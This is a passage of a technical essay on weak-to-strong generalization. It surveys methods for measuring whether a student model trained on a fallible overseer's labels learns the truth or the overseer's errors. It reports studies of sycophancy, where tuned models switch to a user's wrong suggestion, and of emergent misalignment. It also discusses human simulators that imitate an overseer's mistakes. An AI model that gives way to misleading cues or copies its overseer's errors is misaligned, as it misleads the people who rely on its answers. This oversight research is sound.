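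The paper then tested real models, using 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. A supervisor model from the same family, with about 1 billion parameters, labeled 4,000 pairs of chatbot replies, and each checkpoint learned from these labels which reply was more helpful or more harmless. Early checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 for Pythia, did worse than the supervisor. Later ones did better, and then their accuracy leveled off and fluctuated.

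Over the first 50 checkpoints, the students' accuracy rose with linear decodability, the accuracy of a linear probe trained on the correct labels. The table gives R², the share of variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for. The last column replaces decodability with the model's evaluation loss, a standard measure of pretraining progress.

| Model and task | R² with linear decodability | R² with evaluation loss |
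|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Decodability was the better predictor in three of the four cases. Some of the correlation is expected, because both quantities improve early in pretraining and describe how well the features support the same task. The comparison also leaves out the supervisor's error pattern. A checkpoint that makes the correct answers easier to decode might do the same for the errors, and a student's advantage depends on how much easier the correct answers are to decode than the errors.

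These tasks are also poor tests of truth because their "correct" labels, like the chat preference labels in the original weak-to-strong study, are judgments about which reply is better.

### Claims that sound false but are true

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares truth with plausibility directly. Its prompts contain labeled claims whose truth matches how plausible they sound, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", labeled false. The model then judges claims whose truth doesn't match how plausible they sound. These include 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and 277 items based on common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles.

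An overseer who judged claims by how they sound would give the examples in the prompt the same labels as an expert. The labels therefore fit f* and g equally well, and the model's answers to the test claims, where f* and g disagree, depend on its inductive bias. Most weak-to-strong experiments do not isolate this bias, because the student also trains on the supervisor's mistakes.

Wen and colleagues ran the test on checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). The models repeatedly switched between answering by truth and answering by plausibility, rather than progressing steadily toward truth. A model can also answer wrongly because it does not know the fact, but lasting ignorance cannot explain why a checkpoint fails when ones before and after it succeed.

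Such switches can be abrupt. In a related arithmetic test, the answers in the prompt happen to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the model can either do the next sum or continue the sequence. OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

Ordinary noise does not explain the switching. Accuracy on ten common benchmarks was stable over the same checkpoints. The switches also appeared in the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, so a cutoff that turns tiny changes into large ones did not produce them. One further training step hardly changed the results, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not eliminate them.

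Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for a model's limited capacity, and that recent training data determines which one the model uses. In a small follow-up on the arithmetic test, they continued pretraining on text selected to favor one or the other, and the model's behavior stabilized in the direction the text favored. They have not shown that this works for truth and plausibility.

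A linear head with two features illustrates how such a reversal could happen. Let t be +1 for true claims and −1 for false ones, and let s be +1 for claims that sound true and −1 for those that sound false. The representation stores truth with size a and plausibility with size b. If t and s agree on every training example, the output of a briefly trained head is proportional to

a²t + b²s

On a claim that sounds false but is true, this equals a² − b². The head therefore gets every such claim right if the truth feature is larger and every one wrong if the plausibility feature is larger. Either way, it classifies ordinary claims perfectly, which would explain why standard benchmarks do not reveal the change.

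The test uses prompts, which leave the weights unchanged, so it does not directly show what a student would learn from fine-tuning. But fine-tuning results also varied between checkpoints. For example, after the same training in mathematics, a checkpoint that had done well on the prompting tests scored 36.3% on graduate-level science questions, and a later checkpoint that had done poorly scored 29.8%.

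Wen and colleagues also tried to predict from a model's activations and gradients which checkpoints would generalize well. On the tests other than truth, measures of how simple the activations and gradients were had average correlations with generalization of 0.35 to 0.56, even with the best layer chosen afterward. Random numbers chosen the same way reached 0.4. Checkpoints that generalized well could have either simple or complex activations. This weakens any general argument that truth will prevail because it is simpler.

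### Where human-like biases come from

Human error could enter a student through plausibility, or the model could acquire people's biases itself. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 cognitive biases in language models, including anchoring, in which a number mentioned in a question pulls the answer toward it.

To find the source of these biases, they took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's, with three random seeds. The patterns of bias depended more on the pretrained model than on the instruction data. A standard clustering score, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretraining and 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data. The grouping by pretraining was weak but statistically significant, and versions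 of Llama 2 and Mistral fine-tuned by other developers showed the same pattern.

Where the comparison is available, the pretrained models showed little bias before fine-tuning. Their scores on three biases, again on a scale from −1 to 1, were between −0.03 and 0.09. After fine-tuning, T5's scores rose to between 0.17 and 0.50. OLMo's score rose to 0.53 on one bias but became negative on the other two, the reverse of the human tendency. Pretraining seems to influence which biases fine-tuning brings out.

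*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines errors caused by misleading cues in the prompt, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user, an irrelevant argument or incorrectly labeled examples. It counts how often a model switched from a correct answer to the one the cue suggested. The pretrained Llama-3.1-8B switched 11 times, compared with about 5,950 for the version tuned as an assistant. For Gemma, Mistral and OLMo, the pretrained models' counts were 1% to 4% of the tuned models'.

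Qwen-2.5-7B was the exception, with 5,580 changed answers before tuning and about 3,680 after. Its developers had used earlier assistant models to filter its pretraining text and generate some of it. Gupta and colleagues could not test whether this caused the difference. If it did, pretrained models may become more susceptible as more of their training text comes from AI assistants.

A model can represent a cue without acting on it, so Gupta and colleagues also tested whether a probe on the pretrained models' activations could predict which questions the tuned version would get wrong because of the cue. To control for question difficulty, they repeated the test with the cue removed. For suggested answers, the probe's average score in the four model families other than Qwen was 0.70 with the cue and 0.54 without it. For five other types of cue, the averages were 0.54 and 0.52. The pretrained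 models therefore represented something about a user's suggestion that relates to later errors, but very little such information about the other cues.

Such traces can quickly begin to affect a model's answers. In OLMo-2's published checkpoints, cues changed 5.3% of the answers that were otherwise correct before tuning, and 57.7% after the first stage of tuning, which trains on example conversations. This is only one model, but it shows that ordinary instruction training can produce an error that pretrained models rarely make.

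These studies measure a model's own biases, but a model imitating an overseer has to predict the overseer's biases. The historical characters show that a model can express false beliefs while its truth representation stays nearly the same. Similarly, a pretrained model that ignores a misleading suggestion might still learn quickly which suggestions mislead people. Although its low error rate is good evidence of its initial behavior, it is poor evidence of how easily the model would learn the overseer's mistakes.

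### How large an advantage truth needs

The formula for the two-feature head can be extended to an overseer whose errors appear in the training labels. Suppose the overseer judges every claim by how it sounds, and that this gives the right answer on 95% of claims. True and false claims are equally common, as are claims that sound true and false. The correlation between t and s is then 0.9, and after brief training on the overseer's labels the head's output is proportional to

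0.9a²t + b²s

The head answers correctly on the other 5% of claims if 0.9a² > b², which means the truth feature must be at least 5.4% larger than the plausibility feature. If the two are the same size, the head copies the overseer's errors from the first step. If the truth feature is twice as large, the head is right on every claim at first, but it will still learn the errors if it is trained long enough on the same labels.

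The required advantage grows with the overseer's error rate. At 80% accuracy, the correlation is 0.6 and the truth feature must be at least 29% larger. Nobody has measured the corresponding sizes in a language model for a real overseer's errors, and the two features here are far simpler than a real representation. But the calculation suggests that evidence of a truth feature is not enough, because truth can be perfectly decodable and still be the smaller of the two features.

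Pretrained representations probably favor truth most when an overseer's errors are idiosyncratic and the claims resemble familiar text. Pretraining then provides a strong truth feature and few features that track the errors. Representations favor truth less when the errors are popular misconceptions, because the text that teaches a model the facts also repeats the mistakes. An overseer's bias toward confident wording is probably an intermediate case, since pretraining on human writing is very likely to produce a feature for tone.

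## Measuring the preference with trusted labels

To compare how easily a student would learn the truth with how easily it would learn its supervisor's errors, a developer needs items with both the supervisor's label and a trusted label, meaning one known to be correct. Trusted labels can come from experts, problems with known answers, or forecasts whose outcomes are now clear.

There is no standard way to make the comparison. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) still lists characterizing inductive biases as future work and describes choosing a training method for a dataset as largely trial and error. The approach closest to kernel theory is to plot cumulative power for the truth and for the error.

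### From features to power curves

Canatar and colleagues plotted such curves for image labels. The same steps work for a supervisor's errors:

1. Compute the features of each item. They can be the last layer's representation, the activations of an earlier layer, or the gradient of the model's output with respect to its weights.
2. Form the kernel matrix K from the inner products of the items' features.
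3. Find the eigenvectors u_1, u_2, … of K and sort them from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Each is a list of n numbers, one per item, scaled to length 1. They are the finite-sample versions of the kernel's eigenfunctions.
4. Write the trusted labels as a list f* and the supervisor's errors as a list r, defined below.
5. For each list v, plot the cumulative power C(k) against k, using u_i·v as the coefficient on eigenvector i.

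If the curve for f* rises well before the curve for r, the features favor the truth.

The features should match the way the developer plans to train the student. Last-layer activations suit a linear head, and gradients suit fine-tuning, as long as the tangent kernel stays nearly fixed during training. A model with 8 billion weights has 8 billion gradient features per item, but the kernel matrix for 1,000 items has only a million entries. Xue and colleagues found that conclusions from their analysis of linear heads also held for fine-tuning entire language models.

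Training error cannot replace these curves. *On Kernel Eigen-alignments of KRR* (Liu, Fokoue and colleagues, 2026) shows that if all the eigenvalues of K are positive, kernel regression with a small enough ridge fits any labels almost perfectly. Training error would therefore be near zero for the true labels, the supervisor's labels and coin flips alike. In the paper's experiments, error on new inputs grew as the labels' power shifted to eigenvectors further down the order.

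### Removing the truth from the error pattern

Labels coded as +1 and −1 create a trap. The error pattern e = g − f* is zero where the supervisor is right and −2f* where it is wrong. Every error points away from the truth, so e is always correlated with f*, even if the supervisor errs at random. To remove this correlation, split the supervisor's labels into

g = (1 − 2p)f* + r

where p is the error rate. The product of g and f* is +1 on the items the supervisor gets right and −1 on the rest, so its average is 1 − 2p. The remainder r is then uncorrelated with f*. Since g and f* both have power 1, the power of r is 1 − (1 − 2p)² = 4p(1 − p).

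At an error rate of 0.2, the coefficient of f* is 0.6 and the power of r is 0.64. r equals 0.4f* on items the supervisor gets right and −1.6f* on items it gets wrong. Only r can make a classifier's answers wrong, because reducing the coefficient of f* from 1 to 0.6 shrinks the student's outputs without changing their signs.

Plotting e instead of r would make random errors look structured, because a share p of the power of e lies along f*. Suppose the first 50 eigenvectors hold 85% of the truth's power and 5% of the power of a list with no structure. If errors were random at a rate of 0.2, these eigenvectors would hold on average 21% of the power of e (0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 5%). A developer who compared this with 5% might conclude that the errors were about four times as easy to learn as a list with no structure.

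A supervisor that answers "true" too often adds a constant to r. Canatar and colleagues' calculation does not subtract the average from the features, so the top eigenvector can be nearly constant, and this part of r then appears very easy to learn. It is, but a developer who knows how many answers should be "true" can correct the bias by moving the student's cutoff. Subtracting the average of r before plotting separates this bias from errors on particular items.

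### Two supervisors with the same error rate

In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 items and two supervisors, A and B, each wrong on 20% of them. The first 50 eigenvectors hold 85% of the truth's power, 8% of the power of A's r and 60% of the power of B's. For a list with no structure, they would hold about 5%, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, because 50 is 5% of 1,000. A's errors therefore have a little more structure than chance would produce, and B's have much more.

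Consider a student that learns these 50 eigenvectors fully and nothing else. Multiply its output on each item by the correct answer, so that a positive score means the student is right. If the learned parts of f* and r are uncorrelated, which the same coefficients can confirm, the average scores are:

- (1 − 2p)C_f + 2pC_r on items the supervisor got right
- (1 − 2p)C_f − 2(1 − p)C_r on items the supervisor got wrong

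Here C_f and C_r are the shares of the power of f* and r in the first 50 eigenvectors.

| Supervisor | Share of r in the top 50 | Average score where the supervisor was right | Average score where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 5% | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| A | 8% | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| B | 60% | 0.75 | −0.45 |

A's student should correct most of its supervisor's mistakes, nearly as well as if they were random, while B's student should repeat most of its supervisor's. The outcome changes when C_r passes 32%, where the truth and the error cancel on the items the supervisor got wrong. B's student also looks more confident on the items its supervisor got right, so a developer who checked only those might prefer it.

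With enough training, both shares rise to 100% and the student copies either supervisor completely. The result for 50 eigenvectors therefore applies only to a limited amount of training. A developer can choose k by counting the eigenvalues above the threshold κ for the planned number of labels, or can weight each eigenvector's power by its learnability instead of using a sharp cutoff. A single value of k would not show whether the curves for f* and r cross.

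### Learning curves

A developer can also train the student and see what it learns. This takes three sets of labels for the same items: the trusted labels, the supervisor's labels, and the trusted labels with random flips that match the supervisor's error rate. The flips should be split between true and false items in the same proportions as the supervisor's errors. The developer trains a fresh copy of the student on each set with several numbers of labels, such as 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000, and tests all copies against trusted labels on new items.

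Students trained on g and students trained on randomly flipped labels see the same inputs and the same number of errors, so comparing them isolates the effect of the errors' structure. If their accuracy rises together, the supervisor's errors are acting like noise, at least up to that number of labels. If students trained on flipped labels keep improving while those trained on g level off near the supervisor's accuracy, the students trained on g are learning the errors. The copies trained on trusted labels provide the ceiling for accuracy.

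For a linear head with squared error and fixed training settings, the curves and the spectrum describe the same process. The head trained on g equals 0.6 times the head trained on f* plus the head trained on r, so a developer can train a head on r alone and measure how well that head predicts r on new items. Fine-tuning breaks this exact relation, but the curves remain valid because they measure the trained students directly. The curves also take more compute, since three sets of labels, four sizes and five random seeds require 60 training runs, while the spectral method needs one pass to compute features.

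A simpler measure is how often the student agrees with the supervisor on items the supervisor gets wrong. It can be computed from one trained student, but interpreting it requires a baseline, because items that are hard for the supervisor may also be hard for the student. Suppose a student repeats 50% of its supervisor's mistakes on yes-or-no questions, and a copy trained on true labels gets 20% of the same items wrong. The supervisor's labels then account for about 30 percentage points of the student's errors on these items. Goel and colleagues made a related comparison by counting only the items that the supervisor got wrong and the copy got right. With 1,000 test items and a supervisor that is wrong on 5% of them, the measure uses only 50 items, so a rate of 50% has a standard error of 7 points.

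### Description length

Counting the bits needed to communicate the labels reduces a learning curve to a single number. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the inputs and the pretrained model. The sender transmits the labels in order, and before each one, both train the model on the labels sent so far. If the model gives a label probability q, sending it takes −log₂ q bits, so when the model is 90% confident, the label takes 0.15 bits if the prediction is correct and 3.3 bits if it is wrong. The total number of bits is the prequential description length. In practice, experimenters retrain only at a few training-set sizes and use each model to encode the next block of labels. Labels that the model learns from few examples have a short description length.

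Prequential description length depends on the student's features and training, so it measures ease of learning. Christiano's argument about human simulators uses a different description length, the number of bits needed to specify a function.

Random errors set a minimum length for g. If a supervisor flips each correct label at random 20% of the time, the flips alone add an average of 0.72 bits per label, or 722 bits for 1,000 labels, even with a model that predicts the correct labels perfectly. A total well below 722 bits would show that the features predict some of the supervisor's errors. The minimum is lower if the errors fall mostly on one kind of item, so the developer has to calculate it from the separate error rates for true and false items.

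Several early studies linked what a network learns to how easily features can be extracted. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) trained networks on data where two features both predicted the label, and found that they favored the feature that was easier to decode from the untrained network, sometimes even when the other was more predictive. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) proposed using probes to measure a representation's inductive bias rather than the information it contains.

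Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested description length as a predictor. They built 20 small datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In each, a target feature, such as subject-verb agreement, determined the correct label, and a spurious feature, such as sentence length, usually accompanied it. They measured each feature's description length by training the full model to detect it. Then they added examples with the spurious feature alone until the fine-tuned model stopped relying on it.

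The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the fewer training examples separating the two the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract, models learned it even if no training example separated the two features. Comparing the two features' description lengths usually predicted the outcome better than using either length alone. Lovering and colleagues note that they did not show that the relation is causal, because they did not change how extractable a feature was.

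Cruz, Pona and colleagues found the same tendency when they trained GPT-2 by reinforcement learning (*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, 2023). On three tasks with increasingly hard targets, the model earned high reward on examples that contradicted the spurious feature only when such examples made up at least 1%, 5% and 50% of its training data, respectively. They tested only one pair of features at a time and discarded runs that failed to learn the basic task.

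The training labels in both experiments were correct, so every example that separated the two features was evidence against the wrong feature. A supervisor's mistakes are instead evidence for the supervisor's rule. The correlations therefore apply most directly when f* and g agree on all the training items. When the training set includes the supervisor's errors, description length has to predict how many labels it takes to switch the student from f* to g.

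Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a formula for such switches. A candidate rule costs a fixed number of bits to learn, plus some number of bits for each label that it fails to predict with certainty. A learner that minimizes the total prefers the cheap rule when labels are few and the accurate rule when they are many. It switches when the number of labels reaches

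N = (extra bits to learn the accurate rule) / (bits saved per label)

With the overseer who marks confident false claims as true, a student that has learned only whether claims are true can predict the labels on true claims exactly. But 20% of the false claims are labeled "true", so the label on each false claim takes an average of 0.72 bits to encode. Half of the claims are false, so the average over all labels is 0.36 bits. A student that has also learned the exception for tone can predict every label exactly and needs no extra bits. The formula predicts a switch at about 830 labels if that exception takes 300 bits to learn, and at about 280 if it takes 100 bits.

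Marty and colleagues tested the formula with networks trained to judge whether the handwritten digit in an image was small or large. Each image also had a color and a pixel pattern that helped predict the label in training but not later. They estimated how hard each rule was to learn by training a network on data in which only that rule worked. They varied how reliable and how complicated the color and pattern were, and the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

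In one set of experiments, the pixel patterns were the most accurate guide to the label but took many examples to memorize. The networks relied on the digits at intermediate training sizes and on the patterns at larger ones. A supervisor's complicated exceptions could have the same effect. The networks switched more gradually than the formula implies. They also started from random weights, and Marty and colleagues expect pretraining to make some rules easier to learn, which would change the training sizes at which the switches occur. To predict the switch in a pretrained student, a developer would have to measure how hard the rules are for that student to learn.

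### Inductive bias probes

Measuring inductive bias in the strict sense doesn't require any training items that include the supervisor's mistakes. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this situation, called an inductive bias probe. It repeatedly fine-tunes a pretrained model on small artificial datasets and examines how the model extends each one to new inputs.

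Vafa and colleagues first specify a state that should determine the labels. In the board game Othello, the input is a sequence of moves and the state is the resulting board. Each artificial dataset assigns every board a random label of 0 or 1. A model that relies on the board should give the same prediction for two sequences that lead to the same board, and its predictions for different boards should vary independently. They score these properties separately because a model that always gave the same answer would satisfy the first but fail the second.

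The table gives some of their results on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. In the lattice task, the state is one of five positions on a line.

| Model | Lattice, same state | Lattice, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random weights | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
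| LSTM, random weights | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The pretrained models' preferred next move in Othello was legal about 90% of the time. Yet the pretrained transformer was no better than one with random weights at treating equivalent sequences alike, and it was worse at telling boards apart. The models tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves, which was all they had needed for pretraining. Models that scored better on the probes also did better when fine-tuned on new tasks that depended on the board.

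A test on planetary motion had a similar result. A transformer with 109 million weights predicted orbits with an R² above 0.9999. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems, but the same search recovered Newton's law every time from a model given the true state.

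An inductive bias probe tests which of two functions a model will use. An ordinary probe cannot show this, because the activations may predict both functions equally well. To apply the test to a fallible overseer, the developer could draw many small training sets from claims where f* and g agree, fine-tune a copy of the student on each, and count how often it follows f* on claims where they disagree. Averaging over many sets limits the effect of any one unusual sample. The developer needs trusted labels to find the claims where f* and g disagree.

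### Searching for the other solution

A single fine-tuning run shows which solution training reached, but not whether a slightly different run would have reached the other. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such alternatives in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. They trained on one such set with different learning schedules, hoping to find a model that fitted the examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong case.

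That failure suggests that the preference for the broad solution was stable under the schedules they tried, though other changes to training might change it. They could also predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answers to particular questions would be from the model's activations on those questions before the narrow fine-tuning. Some of what determines the outcome may therefore be measurable before fine-tuning.

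Such comparisons can easily pick up irrelevant differences. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) trained models to misbehave and then retrained them on good examples. A few good examples seemed to reverse the damage almost immediately, but much of this effect came from differences in response length. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Comparing training on f* with training on g avoids this problem if only the yes-or-no labels differ. If the supervisor also writes explanations, the correct and mistaken ones should match in length and style.

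### Where the measurements go wrong

The spectral method is least reliable for eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, where a harmless error pattern should lie. Liu and colleagues show that an error in the kernel matrix can disturb an eigenvector more when its eigenvalue is close to its neighbors'. *Data-Driven Tuning in Kernel Specification Tests* (2025) quotes a guarantee in which the number of items needed to estimate the top eigenvectors grows with the inverse square of the eigenvalue gap below them, so halving the gap quadruples the number. For features scaled to length 1 and a gap of 0.01, the guarantee requires about 3.8 million items for 90% confidence, though this is a worst case and real data may need far fewer. The power curve is therefore most trustworthy at values of k where the eigenvalues drop sharply.

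Eigenvalues calculated from a sample are also biased. *Estimating the Spectral Moments of the Kernel Integral Operator* (Chun, Chung and Lee, 2024) shows that the bias is of order 1/P + 1/Q for P items and Q features. With 1,000 items and 4,096 independent features of equal size, the true eigenvalues are all equal, but the sample eigenvalues range from about 0.26 to 2.2, and their order is due to chance. The paper provides an unbiased estimator for sums of powers of the eigenvalues, which helps when comparing the spectra of two models but does not identify which eigenvectors contain the supervisor's errors.

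As a check, the developer fits r on half of the items, using only the top eigenvectors, and then predicts r on the other half. If the errors are random, the predictions should be uncorrelated with the actual values of r on that second half.

The result can also depend on the layer. With 32 layers and a chance level of 5%, the highest share for a structureless list would be about 7% if the layers were independent. A developer who reports only the most striking layer will therefore exaggerate the structure, and could exaggerate the truth's advantage in the same way. To avoid this, the developer can choose the layer on one set of items and measure on another.

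Fine-tuning can change the features, so the developer can repeat the calculation on held-out items after some training on g to see whether the share of r in the top eigenvectors has grown. Learning curves and the description lengths used by Lovering and colleagues already reflect these changes, because each run trains the full model.

The hardest problem to fix is that trusted labels are usually available only for easy items. Experts can check short proofs and everyday facts more readily than a million lines of code, and overseers also make fewer mistakes on easy items. Suppose an overseer is wrong on 2% of easy claims and 30% of hard ones. A set of 1,000 easy claims would contain about 20 mistakes, probably careless ones, while the mistakes on hard claims may come from a consistent misunderstanding. Measured on the easy claims, r could look like noise even if the errors on hard claims follow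 a rule the student would learn quickly. The truth would also look easier to learn than it is, because models represent it most clearly in familiar text.

Developers can look for harder items whose answers they happen to know, or use less knowledgeable overseers on problems that experts can check. Both approaches assume that the errors developers can observe resemble the ones they cannot. If a human simulator agrees with the truth on every trusted item, r is zero and developers cannot measure the preference.

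## What can be measured without trusted labels

A developer without trusted labels still has the inputs, the student's features and the supervisor's labels, and can train any number of students on those labels. This is enough to predict which supervisors will produce better students, but not to distinguish what is correct in the labels from the supervisor's errors.

### Comparing the two models' features

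Xue and colleagues built a label-free metric from their theorem comparing a student trained on a supervisor's labels with one trained on correct labels. The harm from the supervisor's labels, or the average squared difference between the two students' outputs, depends on the correct answers. For large samples, it has an approximate upper limit that does not:

harm ≤ C‖P_s(I − P_w)‖²

C is the average squared label, which is 1 when labels are +1 and −1. The double bars around a matrix denote its operator norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any list of numbers. The norm is large if the student can learn (P_s) some pattern that the supervisor cannot (I − P_w).

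In Xue and colleagues' worked example, the supervisor's useful feature is q = √0.6 y + √0.4 ζ and the student's is y. The norm is √0.4, or about 0.63, so the harm is at most 0.40. The actual harm is 0.16, which is lower because the bound holds even for the worst possible labels. A second norm, ‖P_s(I − P_w)P_s‖, gives exactly 0.16 here, but in experiments the two norms predicted students' errors about equally well.

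For real models, Xue and colleagues estimate the matrices as follows:

1. Run both models on the same unlabeled inputs and record their features. These are last-layer features if training will adjust only a linear head. For full fine-tuning, activations from the whole network worked better.
2. Keep the main features, meaning the principal components whose variance is at least a fraction α of the largest one's. For very long lists of activations, a cheaper version applies the same test to individual activations.
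3. Compute P_w and P_s from the main features as in the theorem, with a number β in each that stands for all regularization, including early stopping.
4. Multiply P_s by I − P_w and find the norm of the result.

They tested the metric in three settings, each with one student and many supervisors.

| Student | Supervisors | Tasks | What training adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT, a chemistry model | 150 small transformers | Three properties of molecules | Linear head |
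| NV-Embed-v2, a text embedding model | 22 other embedding models | Two sets of moral judgments | Linear head |
| Qwen-7B, a language model | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | All weights |

The norm had a strong rank correlation with the student's error on all eight datasets. It also reflected that some of the smallest chemistry models were better supervisors than models twice as wide, probably because they had trained for longer. Among the smaller language models, the norm still predicted the student's error well, although size did not.

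The metric needs no labels once α and β are set, but choosing their values can require labels. For Qwen-7B, Xue and colleagues tried 98 combinations on each dataset and reported the best, which they could identify only by knowing the students' true errors. Even the worst combination gave a correlation of around 0.6, so tuning does not explain the whole result. Some combinations did worse in the test with embedding models, and a developer without labels could not tell which ones to avoid.

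P_w requires the supervisor's internal features, which nobody has for a person, and this is a more serious obstacle for human oversight. Even a complete record of those features might not be enough, because the theorem covers only errors caused by gaps in them, not errors caused by habits such as trusting confident claims.

### Two truths behind the same data

No method that uses only unlabeled data can determine which part of the labels is error. Li and Cai point out that adding any function h to the target and subtracting it from the error leaves the labels unchanged:

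g = f* + e = (f* + h) + (e − h)

For the overseer who marks confident false claims as true, let h be e. The target is now g and the error is zero, so those claims are all true and the overseer labeled them correctly. A student that rejects them corrects the overseer in the original case but makes 100 mistakes in the new one, even though its features, training and disagreement with the overseer are identical in both.

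The second case may seem far-fetched, since it makes the overseer infallible. Li and Cai give a less extreme pair, in which the supervisors err either way and a student trained on correct labels would beat them both. Let u, z and v be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. The student can express u and z but not v. Two supervisors give the labels

g₁ = 2u + z + v and g₂ = −2u + z − v

The truth is either u/2 + v or its negative. In both cases, a student trained by the first supervisor drops v and outputs 2u + z.

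| | If f* = u/2 + v | If f* = −(u/2 + v) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1's error | 1.5u + z | 2.5u + z + 2v |
| Supervisor 1's risk | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 1.5u + z − v | 2.5u + z + v |
| Student's risk | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Change in risk | +1 | −3 |

Dropping v removes part of the truth in the first case and part of the error in the second. For the second supervisor, the changes are reversed. Without trusted labels, any method for deciding whether training helps will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases, no matter how much unlabeled data it uses.

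For a student that outputs s, the missing information is a single number:

gain = ‖g‖² − ‖s‖² − 2⟨f*, g − s⟩

A developer can compute the first two terms from unlabeled data, and they are 6 and 5 for the first supervisor. The last term contains the average product of the truth and v, which is +1 in one case and −1 in the other, so the gain is either −1 or 3.

The best way to combine the supervisors is also ambiguous. The best mixture gives the first supervisor 5/8 of the weight in one case and 3/8 in the other. Equal weights give a risk 0.25 above the best possible in either case, and no method without trusted labels can guarantee a smaller excess in both.

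This is consistent with Xue and colleagues' results, because their metric measures something narrower. In their worked example, the supervisor outputs 0.6y + 0.49ζ and the student outputs 0.6y. A supervisor trained on correct labels would produce the same output if the target were 0.2y + 0.98ζ instead of y. The supervisor's risk would still be 0.40, but the student's would be 1.12 instead of 0.16. The harm is 0.16 for both targets, so the label-free limit is valid for both, but even correct labels could not teach this student most of the second target. Xue and colleagues' tests kept the student and task fixed while changing the supervisor, so this limitation was constant within each comparison and did not affect the ranking.

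### What known training rules reveal

A developer can reduce the ambiguity by assuming something about the student, the supervisors or both. If the student's features can express the whole truth, its gain equals the misfit, which can be measured without labels. A weaker assumption can be enough to show that the gain is positive. If the part of the truth that the student cannot express has power of at most ρ², the gain from the first supervisor lies between 1 − 2ρ and 1 + 2ρ, so training helps whenever ρ is below 0.5. In Li and Cai's example, ρ is 1, so these bounds don't determine whether training helps.

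Knowing how the supervisors learned can also help. Suppose each supervisor's labels come from applying a known rule to the truth, such as least-squares regression on known features. Unlabeled data then determine the truth except for a hidden part, to which none of the supervisors' rules respond. The student's output may still overlap with the directions in which this hidden part lies, and Li and Cai call the overlap leakage. For least-squares and ridge supervisors, they prove a "leakage law":

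- If no student has any leakage, the developer can calculate every student's gain over its supervisor.
- If the students have equal leakage, the developer can calculate how much better one student is than another, but not necessarily whether either beats its supervisor.

Without leakage, the hidden part of the truth adds the same amount to the supervisor's risk and the student's, so it cancels in the difference between them. With equal leakage, it cancels only in comparisons between students.

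The example with y and ζ shows that knowing a rule exactly may not be enough to determine the student's gain. The supervisor can detect only q, so the part of y that is uncorrelated with q is hidden. The student's feature is y, which includes that part, so the student's output has leakage and its gain remains unknown. There would be no leakage if each of the student's features were either one the supervisor used or uncorrelated with all the features the supervisor used. That is unlikely for two separately pretrained models. Also, nobody has an equation for how a person's judgments depend on the truth.

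### What agreement between supervisors reveals

Researchers have inferred accuracy from agreement since at least 1979. Suppose three supervisors label claims +1 or −1, err independently of one another, and are as likely to err on true claims as on false ones. The first agrees with the second on 74% of claims and with the third on 71%, while the second and third agree on 78%. The average products of their labels are therefore 0.48, 0.42 and 0.56. Under these assumptions, each average is the product of two supervisors' correlations with the truth, so the first supervisor's squared correlation is

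0.48 × 0.42 / 0.56 = 0.36

One supervisor's correlation with the true label is 0.6, which means it is 80% accurate. The same calculation gives 90% and 85% for the other two. The data would look the same if all three correlations were negative, so the developer also has to assume that the supervisors do better than chance.

Shared errors undermine this method. Three supervisors with the same misconceptions would always agree, and the calculation would rate them all 100% accurate. An error they all make cancels when one label is subtracted from another, so comparing their labels can't detect it. This is a practical concern because Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes overlap.

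Choosing supervisors for a student requires a different independence assumption. Li and Cai write each supervisor's labels as a multiple of the truth plus a remainder, and assume the remainder is uncorrelated with the students trained by the other supervisors. Independent errors do not guarantee this. With at least three supervisors, this assumption determines everything needed to weight them except one common factor. Trusted labels can supply that factor, but whether the student beats its supervisors remains unknown.

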